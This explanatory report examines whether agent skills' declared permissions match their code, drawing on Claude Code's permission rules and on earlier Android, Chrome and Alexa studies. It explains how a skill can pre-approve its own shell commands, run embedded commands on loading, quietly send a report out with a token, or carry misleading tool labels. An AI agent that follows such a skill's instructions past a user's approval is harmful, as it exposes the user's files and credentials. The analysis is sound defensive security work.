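# Do the declared permissions of agent plugins and skills match what they do?

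## What is an agent skill, and what does it declare?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it act on a computer by running commands, opening and editing files, and fetching web pages. The harness carries out the model's requests and asks the user before carrying out some of them. An agent doesn't automatically know how a particular firm files its expenses or lays out its quarterly report. A skill supplies that knowledge in a folder of written instructions, often with programs and reference files, that the agent reads when a task calls for it. Anyone can publish a skill. It can come with a short list of the tools it uses, but the skill's author writes that list, so users who install the skill have to decide how much to trust it.

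Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard two months later. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. By then, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Authors had published about 1 million skills, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times.

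Jones, in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, traces both large totals to skills.sh, a public directory run by the web company Vercel, and says the site reached them in seven months. An earlier Vercel count was 69,000 skills and 2 million installs. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, cite counts from other sources. A crawl of one marketplace found 15,082 skills in December 2025, and a second crawl a month later found 73,193. By March 2026, another team had counted 238,180 distinct skills across three platforms and the code-hosting site GitHub. The growth is hard to dispute, but people copy skills from one repository to another, so a million listings may well hold far fewer than a million different skills, and install counts measure downloads rather than people.

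### Inside the folder

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill needs only one file, named SKILL.md. The file opens with a header of six structured fields between two rows of dashes. The instructions follow in ordinary text, in any format the author likes. Authors can also add a folder of scripts (usually Python, Bash or JavaScript), a folder of reference documents, and templates or data.

| Field | Required | Contents |
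| - | - | - |
| `name` | Yes | Up to 64 characters |
| `description` | Yes | What the skill does and when to use it, up to 1,024 characters |
| `license` | No | Terms of use |
| `compatibility` | No | Free text on what the skill needs, such as software packages or network access |
| `metadata` | No | Any further labels and values |
| `allowed-tools` | No | Tools the author wants pre-approved; still experimental |

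Only `allowed-tools` resembles a list of permissions. An entry such as `Bash(git:*) Read` covers running the version-control program git through the Bash shell and reading files. The resemblance is partly misleading, because the field pre-approves those tools for use without asking the user but leaves the agent's other tools available. The format has no structured field for credentials (passwords, access tokens) or for environment variables, which are named values that an operating system passes to a program and which developers often use to store credentials. An author can mention either in the description or under `compatibility`, but Pandey and colleagues point out that software can't reliably compare free text with what a package does.

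When the specification appeared, the programmer Simon Willison liked its brevity but found it "quite heavily under-specified". Willison (2025) cited `metadata` and `allowed-tools` as examples, the latter because support for it may vary between agents. Products have since diverged. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts fourteen header fields beyond the standard six and, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, ignores unrecognized fields without reporting an error. Nesbitt, in a security review of skill registries, describes manifests with a `requires.env` field, in which the author names the secrets a skill needs. This declaration only reaches agents that read the field.

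### From installation to action

Users can install a skill with one command, such as Vercel's `npx skills add` followed by the package's name. Agents differ slightly in what they do next, but Agent Skills' developer guide, *How to add skills support to your agent*, describes the common sequence.

1. When a session starts, the harness searches certain folders, some in the current project and some in the user's home directory, for anything that contains a SKILL.md file.
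2. It reads each header and gives the model a catalog of names and descriptions, at a cost of 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill.
3. The user asks for something. In most agents no keyword rule picks the skill: the model compares the request with the catalog and loads whatever it judges relevant. The user can also call a skill by name.
4. The full instructions enter the conversation. The model opens further files, or runs scripts, as the instructions refer to them.

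The tool list plays a small part in this. The guide's minimum record for a harness to keep on each skill contains only the name, description and file location. Most agents with a special tool for loading skills also strip the header before passing on the instructions, so the model that carries out a skill may never receive what its author declared.

An agent may not see a skill's code before running it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files. Claude starts with one line about the skill in its catalog, reads SKILL.md when the user mentions a PDF, and then reads a second file, forms.md, because the task is to fill in a form. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts the form's fields, and Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into its context. This saves tokens and gives the same result every time,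 but it also lets an agent run a stranger's program based on a one-sentence description.

In Claude Code, an author can mark a line of SKILL.md as a shell command, and the harness runs the command and pastes in its output before the model sees any of the text. Nesbitt observes that this contradicts most users' understanding that the agent proposes an action and they approve it. Anthropic notes that loaded instructions also remain in the conversation over later turns, so they outlast the task that called for them.

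### Plugins and tool servers

Skills are easy to confuse with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and MCP servers. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent a set of named operations, such as "create invoice" in an accounting system. A skill adds know-how about using such tools. For example, it might explain the order in which a firm wants its invoices created, checked and sent.

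Anthropic's *Plugins overview* describes a plugin as a directory that Claude Code installs as one unit, containing skills, MCP servers, hooks (automations that run on certain events) and other components. Most plugins come from a marketplace, a catalog that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Skills have their own registries, such as ClawHub and skillsmp, though Nesbitt found that many registries amount to curated lists of GitHub repositories.

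Instructions and connections are less separate in practice than these definitions suggest, because a script inside a skill can contact any internet service the computer can reach, even without an MCP server. So a user can't tell much about where data might go from the fact that a package contains only a skill.

### Whose access does a skill use?

An app on a modern phone needs permission to turn on the camera, but a skill usually requests none, because it works through an agent that already has access. Pandey and colleagues describe installation as copying a folder to where the agent looks for skills, after which the skill operates inside the agent's session, with the agent's shell, files, network connection and credentials. The operating system limits what the agent can reach, and the harness determines which tools the agent has and which of them need consent. The skill adds instructions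 and code within those limits. Installing it creates no new privileges on the machine, but it gives the skill's author an ongoing way to direct an agent that may already have extensive privileges.

Skills also inherit earlier approvals. If a user has allowed shell commands, file edits and network access for the session, every skill in that session has all three, Nesbitt writes. How much damage a skill could do depends on the set-up. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that takes instructions through messaging apps. OpenClaw treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. If its sandbox is on, commands run inside an isolated container. Otherwise, they run directly on the user's machine with full access to files and processes.

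An older computer security term for this situation is *ambient authority*, which means that a program has access simply because of where it runs, without a grant for the particular action. For example, a script that a user starts from a terminal can typically open that user's tax records without being given specific permission. This makes it hard to achieve *least privilege*, the ideal that each program gets only the access its job requires, because access depends on where the program runs.

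A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected system directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its debugging output in a file there, which happened to be the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. It had followed its instructions and used only its legitimate access. An agent with a hostile skill is in much the same position because it can open the user's files, which the skill's author cannot, and it reads the author's instructions.

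### A skill that uploads reports

Pandey and colleagues sketch a hypothetical skill that makes these ideas concrete. Its instructions direct the agent to run a Python script from the skill's folder. The script reads a report from the user's disk, takes an access token from an environment variable, and sends the report to an outside service. Suppose, going beyond their sketch, that the skill is called report-upload and has this header:

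```yaml
---
name: report-upload
description: Uploads a finished report to the reporting service.
allowed-tools: Read Write
---
```

Nothing about it is malicious. Compare the tool list with the folder, though, and most of the entries disagree.

| Kind of action | On the tool list | In the package |
| - | - | - |
| Read a file | Yes | Yes |
| Write a file | Yes | No |
| Run a shell command | No | Yes |
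| Read a credential | No | Yes |
| Send data over the network | No | Yes |

*Under-declaration* means that a package can do something its declaration leaves out, as with the shell command, the token and the upload here. *Over-declaration* means that the declaration lists access the package does not use, as with file writing. One header can have both faults, so a study that reports the two rates separately may count some skills twice.

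The verdict also depends on which text counts as the declaration. Pandey and colleagues use the `allowed-tools` field, and they leave credentials out of their comparison because the field has no way to list them. By their method, report-upload fails to declare the shell and the network, but the token does not count against it. *SkillConsist* (2026) defines declared behavior more broadly, as whatever a skill claims to provide. It looks for declared behavior that is not implemented, implemented behavior that is not declared, and conflicts between the two. By that definition, the first word of report-upload's description discloses the upload, but a reader still would not learn about the token.

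*Over-privilege* means having or using more access than the job requires, whether or not anyone declared that access. *SkillScope* (2026) judges it against the task the user intended. If the user asks to have the quarterly report uploaded, then reading the report, presenting a token and contacting the service are all part of the job. The skill is under-declared but, as far as those actions go, not over-privileged. If the user only wanted a summary and the agent picked report-upload because the request contained the word "report", then sending the file anywhere exceeds the task, even if the header declares everything the skill does. Over-privilege of this kind can't be determined from the folder alone because it depends on the request, and *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) draws the same conclusion from SkillScope's results. A token can also make a skill over-privileged. For example,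 a token that permits deleting every report on the service gives too much access to a skill that adds one report, even if the script never deletes anything.

A complaint that a skill's permissions are "wrong" can mean three things, each with a different remedy. The declaration may be inaccurate, which someone can investigate by comparing the header with the package. It may have no effect on whether a user installs the skill, whether a registry lists it, or when the harness asks the user for approval. Or nothing may enforce it, so the skill can exceed its listed permissions if its author wants it to.

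In report-upload, whether the header is accurate is separate from whether anything restricts the script. If a reviewer notices the missing entries and the author corrects the header, the declaration becomes accurate, but the script still sends the same report with the same token. A user might read the corrected header and decide not to install the skill, even though nothing enforces the declaration. If the author never corrects the header but the harness runs every script in a sandbox with no network connection, the header is still wrong and the report stays on the user's disk.

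## What does a declaration change when a skill runs?

Because `allowed-tools` only pre-approves tools, it can make a Claude Code session more permissive but not stricter. The field seems to have worked this way from the start. *Agent Skills Spec*, an early version of the format, already describes it as a list of pre-approved tools and adds that only Claude Code supports it.

### The git-commit example

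Anthropic illustrates the field with a skill called commit, which saves changes to a git repository. Its header contains this line:

```yaml
allowed-tools: Bash(git add *) Bash(git commit *) Bash(git status *)
```

When the user types `/commit`, Claude Code loads the instructions. For the rest of that turn, Claude can select files, commit them and check the repository's status without asking for permission. The pre-approval ends when the user sends another message, although the instructions stay in the conversation.

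Suppose the model then decides to run `git push`, which sends the commits to a server. The list doesn't mention that command, but it doesn't block it either. The call goes through the same checks as any other, which Anthropic sets out in the documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building agents on Claude Code):

1. Hooks, which are the user's own automations, can deny the call.
2. A matching deny rule blocks it, whatever mode the session is in.
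3. A matching ask rule sends it for confirmation.
4. The session's permission mode may settle the matter. One mode, `bypassPermissions`, approves almost everything that gets this far.
5. A matching allow rule approves it.
6. If nothing has decided the call by now, the person or application in charge of the agent does.

A skill's list behaves like an allow rule, and deny and ask rules override it. In the default mode, `git push` would reach the last step and prompt the user. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it would run at step four, with or without the skill's list. To block `git push`, a user has to add a deny rule, such as `Bash(git push *)`, to Claude Code's settings.

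Anthropic describes one setup in which an allow list helps restrict an agent. The developer writes the list and selects a mode that denies any call that would otherwise prompt for approval, unless the call is on the list. The restriction comes from the mode. A skill that brought its own `allowed-tools` into such a session would presumably widen what the agent could run, since each entry would approve calls that the mode would otherwise deny.

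### Tutorials that call it a boundary

People used to phone permissions mistakenly read a list like this as a maximum, and some published advice makes the same mistake. Claude Ninja's tutorial *Allowed Tools* says the field creates a "safety boundary" and that a skill can perform only the actions the user has authorized. A skill listed on SkillsMP teaches the same thing with an example named safe-reader, whose header lists three tools for opening and searching files. In Claude Code, safe-reader could still ask to run a shell command, or run one without asking if the session already allowed it.

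SkillShield (2026), a guide from the maker of a skill scanner, says that a skill with only git on its list can't directly execute arbitrary code. This is doubtful even as a description of git, because git runs programs called hooks when it commits, and the guide itself warns that such a skill could modify them.

*Lesson 03* of Claude with Skills explains pre-approval correctly, then adds that the user has already consented by invoking the skill. That is fair for the commit skill, whose header stops Claude from starting it unprompted. But by default, the model can also invoke a skill that seems relevant, and the skill author's pre-approvals then apply even though the user didn't choose the skill.

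### Changes in the documentation during 2026

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it applies some of the settings stored there. In May 2026, an Anthropic page said that a project skill's `allowed-tools` list took effect only after the user accepted this workspace trust dialog. By late November, the page said that the list doesn't depend on workspace trust. Claude Code applies it even in a one-off, non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can "grant itself broad tool access" and advises users to review the lists in a repository before running Claude Code there.

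The difference matters because a developer who copies a stranger's repository to try it out also gets any skills in its `.claude/skills` folder, without choosing to install them. Under the May description, the developer had to accept the trust dialog before the stranger's pre-approvals applied. Under the November description, individual users have to rely on their own deny and ask rules. Organizations can also set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes recent versions of Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills. Anthropic gives version numbers for many other changes but not for this one, so the new wording may correct an old description rather than record a change in the software.

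The newer page also adds a `disallowed-tools` field, which removes the listed tools while a skill is active. In May, the page gave deny rules as the only way to do this. The field does restrict the agent, but the skill's author writes it, and the restriction ends when the user sends their next message, while the skill's instructions remain. Anthropic's example is a background skill that should never stop to ask the user a question, which is more about reliability than safety. The field isn't part of the open standard, and claude.ai rejects uploaded skills that contain it.

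Claude Code ignores unrecognized field names, so misspelling `disallowed-tools` leaves every tool available without warning. Misspelling `allowed-tools` only causes some extra prompts.

### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

Pre-approval has its strongest effect on the embedded shell commands that Claude Code runs while it loads a skill. One of Anthropic's example skills summarizes a pull request, a proposed code change. Three embedded commands use GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, to fetch the changes, the comments and the names of the affected files.

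Claude Code never asks for permission to run these commands while it loads the skill. It checks each one against the permission rules and, in most modes, abandons the whole skill unless the rules allow every command, even where an ordinary call would have prompted the user. The skill's author can avoid this failure by pre-approving the commands, which is why the example lists `Bash(gh *)`.

So here, leaving a command off the list can keep the skill from loading. But the same author writes both the command and the entry that allows it. According to Anthropic, a skill in a freshly copied repository could include both, and Claude Code would run the command as soon as the user or the model invoked the skill, unless a deny or ask rule matched.

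There are some exceptions. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. An embedded command that still needs approval in this mode goes back to Claude, which requests it as an ordinary call that the second model can review. Claude Code doesn't run embedded commands on the user's machine if the skill came from the user's claude.ai account. Users and administrators can also turn off embedded commands for most other skills.

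### What the field can't express

An entry names a tool, which gives little indication of what the agent will access. `Read` doesn't identify a folder, and `Bash(git:*)` doesn't identify a repository or a server. Anthropic shows skill authors how to pre-approve a script in the skill's own folder with an entry such as `Bash(${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/render.sh *)`. That entry is accurate if the skill runs the script, but it covers anything the script does, from drawing a chart to uploading the user's photographs. Pandey and colleagues point out more generally that even an accurate declaration can't establish the limits of what happens through a shell or a script.

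Credentials and environment variables have no field of their own. The closest is `compatibility`, which holds up to 500 characters of free text. One of Agent Skills' examples reads "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet". The field helps a user work out whether a skill will run on a given computer, and the standard says most skills don't need it. Claude Code accepts the field but doesn't act on it, so an author could write "works offline" there even if a script in the skill contacts the internet.

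Developers have proposed adding fields to the standard for credentials, capabilities, environment variables and required permissions. Pandey and colleagues found four such proposals in the standard's repository, all still open in late August 2026. The one on required permissions began as an issue and became a discussion in March.

GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* describes how, before Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, people made proposals in GitHub discussion threads while Anthropic kept control of the specification. The new arrangement could speed up changes, but two days after the October transfer, the specification still had the same six fields, with no permission field added.

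Others have written their own formats in the meantime. *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, proposes a manifest with a permissions block that names the individual files a skill may read and write. It also aims to preserve those permissions when someone converts a skill from one agent's format to another's. A code change titled *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata*, apparently for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, lets an author declare network access and the folders a skill may read and write, but it left connecting these permissions to a sandbox for a later change. Declaring permissions is easier than enforcing them, because a list of files restricts a skill only if another program blocks access to all other files. Several research systems would enforce such limits on skills.

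### Android and Chrome

Android and Chrome already enforce declared permissions for apps and browser extensions. An Android developer lists permissions in a manifest inside the app. The system grants some, such as internet access, automatically at installation. For more sensitive ones, such as the camera or contacts, the app must also ask the user while it is running. Android runs each app under its own user identity and checks that identity's permissions when the app tries to do something protected. If the developer left the camera out of the manifest, the app's attempt to open the camera fails.

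Chrome extensions have a manifest too, and the browser uses it to decide which functions to provide. If the developer doesn't declare access to cookies, the browser's cookie functions don't exist for that extension. The developer also has to declare access to particular websites. When an update adds permissions that trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them.

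Neither Android permissions nor skill declarations control what a developer does with access once it is granted. An Android app with permission to read contacts and use the internet can upload the contacts. But Android refuses any access the app didn't declare, so the declaration sets a maximum. Pandey and colleagues think this explains why app developers tended to ask for too much, whereas skill authors more often list too little.

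Skills lack the separate identity that this kind of checking requires. A shell command that comes from a skill looks much like one that comes from the user's own request, since the same agent runs both. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* acknowledges that grith's own security proxy, which monitors coding agents, can detect that a Claude session opened a file or contacted a server but can't identify the skill responsible.

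### Tool annotations and declared requirements

MCP servers can annotate the operations they offer, for example as read-only or as able to destroy data. The server's developer writes these annotations, and the protocol defines them as hints that an agent shouldn't trust unless it trusts the server. Labeling a "delete invoice" operation as read-only doesn't stop it from deleting the invoice. Pandey and colleagues point to a pending proposal, SEP-2385, for an authorization manifest for MCP tools.

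Claude Code gives these labels a limited role. If a server marks a tool as requiring user interaction, Anthropic says, the call requires confirmation even when an allow rule matches. A false label of this kind leads to little more than an unnecessary question. When Claude is only planning, a call to a tool marked read-only can go to the reviewing model rather than to the person or application in charge. A dishonest server has more to gain from this label, because it can replace a person's decision with a model's. A skill's `allowed-tools` goes further, because the author's declaration removes the prompt.

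ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, can record some information that the standard leaves out. OpenClaw's *Skill format* puts `requires.env` and several other fields under the standard's `metadata` heading. `requires.bins` lists the programs a skill needs, `primaryEnv` names its main credential, and `envVars` can describe both required and optional environment variables.

ClawHub's security analysis compares these entries with the package. For example, it flags a mismatch if the code refers to `TODOIST_API_KEY`, a credential for a to-do service, but the header doesn't list it. This gives authors a reason to be accurate, although OpenClaw describes these fields as requirements for running the skill, not limits on it. There is no field for the servers a skill contacts.

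Skills can also get secrets from sources other than environment variables. According to ClawHub's analysis, one skill declares no credentials, but its instructions rely on a separate program that reads them from the operating system's keychain. ClawHub considered this normal for a tool that manages secrets. A skill that uses credentials can therefore accurately declare no environment variables.

Another field, `install`, lists software to fetch from package managers such as Homebrew, so this kind of declaration directly adds code to the user's computer. Nesbitt (2026) warns that installing one skill can run install commands from a manifest the user never read, across several package managers.

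Dreadnode, whose agent platform also supports skills, describes `allowed-tools` as advisory. The platform shows the list to the model as guidance but doesn't enforce it. Hermes Agent adds a field for required environment variables. If one is missing when a skill loads, the program prompts the user for it in a masked box and stores it without showing it to the model. This gives skill authors a convenient way to collect tokens, which is probably a better incentive to declare them than a warning from a registry.

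| Declaration | Who writes it | Who checks it | What happens on undeclared use |
| - | - | - | - |
| Android permissions | App developer | Android; also the user, for sensitive permissions | Android refuses the action |
| Chrome permissions | Extension developer | Chrome; also the user, when there is a warning | Chrome withholds the function or the special access to a site |
| MCP annotations | Server developer | The agent's software, if it chooses to use them | The operation can still run, under the agent's usual rules |
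| ClawHub requirements | Skill author | ClawHub's security analysis | ClawHub flags undeclared environment variables |
| `allowed-tools` in Claude Code | Skill author | Claude Code matches calls to the list but doesn't compare the list with the package | The user's usual rules apply, often with a prompt |
| `allowed-tools` in Dreadnode | Skill author | No enforcement; the model reads it as guidance | The list doesn't block the tool |
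| `compatibility` in Claude Code | Skill author | Nobody | Nothing |

### What would happen to report-upload?

The report-upload skill lists only `Read Write`, leaving out its shell command, token and upload. An Android app that didn't declare internet access would fail when it tried to connect, so an honest developer would probably discover the mistake during the first test.

On ClawHub, the analysis should flag the undeclared token. The author could fix that by adding one line under `requires.env`, but the report would still go to the same place. In Dreadnode's agent, the model would receive instructions to use the shell and a list that omits it, and the software wouldn't resolve the contradiction.

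In Claude Code's default mode, the user would see a prompt before the script ran, because the list doesn't include the shell. The prompt would show the command, but the token and the destination might appear only inside the script. If the user approved, the script would open the report without using Claude's `Read` tool. The `Write` entry would have more effect, even though the skill doesn't need it, because it would let Claude write files for the rest of the turn without asking. Pandey and colleagues point out that an omission misleads a reviewer but leaves the prompt in place, while an unnecessary entry removes a prompt and so changes what the session permits.

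Now suppose the skill's author deletes `Write` from the header and adds an entry for the upload script. The header would describe the skill more accurately, but Claude Code would no longer ask before running the script that sends the report.

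## How accurate were declarations in phones, browsers and voice assistants?

Researchers have compared developers' declarations with their software since about 2010, mostly on platforms that refuse any access an app hasn't declared. The usual mistake on Android was requesting too many permissions. In the best-known study, about a third of apps requested at least one permission they didn't need, though most of those requested only one extra. Where nobody enforces the declaration, as with the privacy labels in app stores, developers seem more often to declare too little.

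### Finding unneeded Android permissions

To spot an unneeded permission, a researcher has to know which permissions an app needs, and Android's documentation was a poor guide to this in 2011. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) determined the requirements by experiment and built Stowaway, a tool that compares an app's code with its manifest.

1. The researchers modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then ran thousands of small tests that called the system's functions. The tests covered 85% of those functions. By repeating calls with and without a permission, the researchers confirmed which permissions each function needed. The result was a map from functions to permissions.
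2. Stowaway took apart a compiled app and listed the system functions that its code called.
3. It looked up each function in the map, which gave the largest set of permissions the app might need.
4. It compared that set with the manifest. Any permission that appeared only in the manifest was unnecessary.

Suppose an app declares access to contacts and Bluetooth, and its code calls functions that read contacts but none that use Bluetooth. Stowaway would report the Bluetooth permission as unnecessary.

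The team analyzed 940 apps, most of them popular, downloaded in October 2010. They examined 40 by hand. Stowaway flagged 18 of these as having unnecessary permissions, and 17 did. It flagged 323 of the other 900, or 36%.

Some of those 323 warnings are less reliable than others. Most of the apps used reflection, which lets a program choose a function by name while it runs, and in 105 apps Stowaway couldn't identify the function. It flagged 53% of those apps, compared with 33% of the remaining 795. After allowing for false alarms, Felt and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the 795 had unnecessary permissions. The true figure could be higher, because Stowaway counted a permission as needed even if the code that used it never ran.

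The flagged apps usually had few unnecessary permissions. Of those in the group of 795, 56% had one and 94% had four or fewer. The researchers concluded that developers were trying to declare the right permissions, since a developer who didn't care could have requested dozens.

### Removing them

Bartel, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface*, wanted developers to be able to delete the excess, which they called the *permission gap*. Their tool, COPES, builds its map by analyzing Android's own code instead of running tests. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Here is their example, with names added for the permissions:

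| System function | Needs contacts | Needs location | Needs Bluetooth | App calls it |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | No | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | No | No |

COPES treats the last column as a list of ones and zeros, (1, 1, 1, 0), and the three middle columns as a matrix. It multiplies the two, using "or" in place of addition, and gets (1, 0, 0), so the app needs only contacts. If the manifest lists contacts and location, the gap is location, and the developer can delete that line.

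COPES found a gap in 94 of 742 apps from an alternative store (13%) and 124 of 679 from Google's store (18%). The introduction to a longer version, *Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework* (Bartel, Klein and colleagues, 2014), gives a total of only 129 across both stores, which would leave 35 for Google's. The figure of 124 is probably right, because the researchers also report the percentages of apps with one, two, and three or more extra permissions, and those percentages correspond to whole numbers of apps out of 124 but not out of 35.

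These rates are lower than Stowaway's, but that doesn't mean developers had improved. Bartel's team discarded every app that used reflection or loaded code while running, which excluded two-thirds of its sample from Google's store. In the Stowaway study, apps with hard-to-trace reflection had the highest rate of warnings. COPES's map also left out some permissions, including camera and external storage, which were both among the ten that Stowaway most often found unnecessary.

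The two maps agree fairly well. Of the 671 functions the researchers could compare, COPES assigned the same permissions as Stowaway to 552 and extra ones to 119. It never missed a permission that Stowaway had found. Tests can miss a permission check that happens only in unusual circumstances, and code analysis can include a check that never happens in practice. Bartel and colleagues therefore suggest using both methods to get a lower and an upper bound on the permissions an app needs.

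In a separate check, the team found that seven of the 82 apps that declared camera access didn't use the camera, and three of the 35 that declared audio recording didn't record audio. The team confirmed that these apps didn't need the permission by deleting it from each manifest and running the app again.

Deleting an unused permission makes an Android app safer. Bartel and colleagues describe an app that declares the camera permission but never uses it, and that contains a library with a security flaw. An attacker who exploits the flaw can take pictures, because Android grants the permission to the whole app, including any code the attacker runs inside it. If the developer deletes the permission from the app's manifest, the attacker can't use the camera.

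### Browser extensions

Firefox extensions in 2010, much like agent skills today, ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read any of the user's files and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges. These extensions were over-privileged because the browser gave every extension the same access, not because their developers had requested it.

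The study also found that 76% of the extensions used more powerful functions than they needed, which made it hard to reduce their access. Adding a permission list alone to Firefox would have achieved little if most extensions had to request a very powerful function for a modest task. Barth and colleagues proposed a new system with narrower permissions, and Google adopted the design for Chrome.

Developers of Chrome extensions then had to choose which permissions to request. *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011) surveyed the permissions requested by 1,000 Chrome extensions and several hundred Android apps. It mainly examined whether developers request less than full privileges when they can, rather than whether their software uses everything they request.

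*A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) compared the permissions requested in each Chrome extension's manifest with the calls in its code. Almost half of the extensions requested permissions they didn't use. Most of these had one or two unused permissions, but 192 had at least four. These counts exclude permissions that the researchers considered harmless, such as showing notifications, which more than 300 extensions requested without using. The overall rate is higher than Stowaway's for Android, but the researchers give much less evidence about how often their method was wrong.

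Google announced a new extension format, Manifest V3, in 2020. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) found that fewer than 5% of extensions had switched before Google paused the transition in 2023, although by 2024 nine in ten new extensions used the format. V3 removed or replaced several functions that malicious extensions had abused, but a malicious extension built for the study still worked under V3.

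Developers have continued to request broad access to websites despite narrower functions. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) collected the manifests of 122,951 Chrome extensions and 37,783 Firefox extensions in March 2024. Among the extensions with permission to give the browser rules for blocking or changing network requests, 68% could modify requests to any website.

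That isn't an over-request rate, because an ad blocker has to work on every site its user visits. An extension that adds a button to one shopping site can list the same permission for all websites without needing it. Telling the two apart would require checking what each extension does with its access, which neither of these 2024 studies did.

### Alexa skills

Amazon also calls the voice apps on its Alexa assistant *skills*. They run on Amazon's servers or the developer's own, so outside researchers can't inspect their code as they can with an Android app. In *SkillVet*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) instead used public information, comparing the personal data each skill requested through Amazon's permission system with the statements about that data in its privacy policy.

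They collected 199,295 listings from 11 national stores in July 2020. Many Alexa skills appeared in several stores, which left 112,029 distinct ones. Only 2,608 of these requested any personal data through the permission system. The researchers examined the policies of the 1,758 in English-speaking stores:

| Privacy policy | Alexa skills |
| - | - |
| Accounts for every permission requested | 1,010 |
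| Mentions the data vaguely, or covers only some permissions | 306 |
| Doesn't mention the data, doesn't exist, or has a dead link | 442 |

43% of the policies were incomplete or missing. That figure refers to 748 Alexa skills, not 43% of the 199,295 in the study's headline.

This study measured whether Alexa skills' privacy policies disclosed the data the skills requested. Pandey and colleagues list it among the studies that found developers asking for more than they need, but it didn't measure need. A skill that uses the address it requests to find nearby restaurants fails if its policy never mentions the address, while a skill that requests the address for no reason passes if its policy discloses the request.

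A few permission requests do seem to go beyond what was needed. One hospital's Alexa skill, which helped staff complete a daily COVID-19 questionnaire, requested their location and postal code, although the web version of the questionnaire asked for neither. Edu and colleagues couldn't say how common such excessive requests were.

The researchers did find a way around the permission system. Amazon controls access to data in the user's Amazon account, but an Alexa skill can also ask the user to log in to an account elsewhere, which is called account linking. Twice as many skills used account linking as requested any permissions. The researchers went through the process for 70 randomly chosen skills that used it, and 65 requested personal data. One, a revision aid for British secondary school students, requested permission for the user's name and email address, then asked for a postal address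 during the login.

An Alexa skill can also ask users for personal information aloud, without requesting a permission. The team tried 100 skills that used neither permissions nor account linking. Of the 45 that held a conversation, three did this.

Amazon enforced its permissions throughout, so the revision aid couldn't have obtained the user's email address from Amazon without declaring it. But enforcement covered only data from Amazon, and developers didn't have to declare what they collected from another source.

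### Why developers asked for too much

Android developers had trouble finding out which permissions to declare. The official documentation listed permission requirements for 78 functions, but Felt and colleagues found 1,259 that checked permissions. Six of the 78 documented requirements didn't match their test results. One named a permission that doesn't exist, and five apps in the study had requested it.

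Developers filled the gaps with guesses and advice from message boards. In May 2011, one of the top Google results for a certain Wi-Fi notification included the false claim that an app needed a permission to receive it. One app in the hand-checked sample used that notification and had the unnecessary permission. Other developers seem to have guessed from permission names. Android had one permission for checking the state of the network and another for the Wi-Fi connection, and developers often requested both when they needed only one.

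Some developers requested permissions for work that their app handed to another app. Of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily, 81% took pictures by opening the phone's own camera app, which was the only one that needed the permission. Of those that requested internet access unnecessarily, 82% just opened a page in the browser. These developers declared what would happen when someone used their app. That is a sensible reading of a permission list, but Android required permissions only for what the app did itself.

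Other developers left permissions in the manifest after removing the code that needed them. Some apps could still fake the phone's location, which is rarely useful except for testing a map. About 8% of the over-privileged apps requested location permissions that Android had retired in 2008.

Broad permissions also give apps access they don't need, which tools like Stowaway don't count. In Android 2.2, one Bluetooth function only returned information but required the permission for changing Bluetooth settings. An app that used the function had to request that permission, so Stowaway would correctly have classified the request as necessary. But the app could then change settings it had no reason to change. The published rates therefore understate unnecessary access, because they count only unnecessary entries in the manifest.

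Developers also had a reason to request permissions before their apps needed them. Android didn't update an app automatically if the new version required more permissions. A developer planning to add photo sharing next year could avoid this by requesting camera access now. Felt and colleagues mention this incentive but couldn't tell how many developers acted on it, and their evidence for confusion is much stronger.

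Confusion alone would lead developers to request too few permissions as well as too many. But a missing permission made the app crash, as Bartel and colleagues point out, while an extra one had no visible effect. Developers would therefore have fixed most of the omissions, but not the extra permissions, before researchers examined the finished apps.

### Privacy labels

In December 2020, Apple began giving each app in its store a privacy label that shows which kinds of data the app collects and whether the developer uses them to track people. Google added a similar Data safety section to its store in 2022. Developers fill in both, and Apple and Google do little to verify the answers. Neither label affects what the app can do. For example, an iPhone app still needs permission to read the user's contacts, but the phone doesn't check the label before letting the app upload them.

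An app doesn't crash when its developer leaves something out of its label, so the labels are more like a skill's declaration than Android permissions are.

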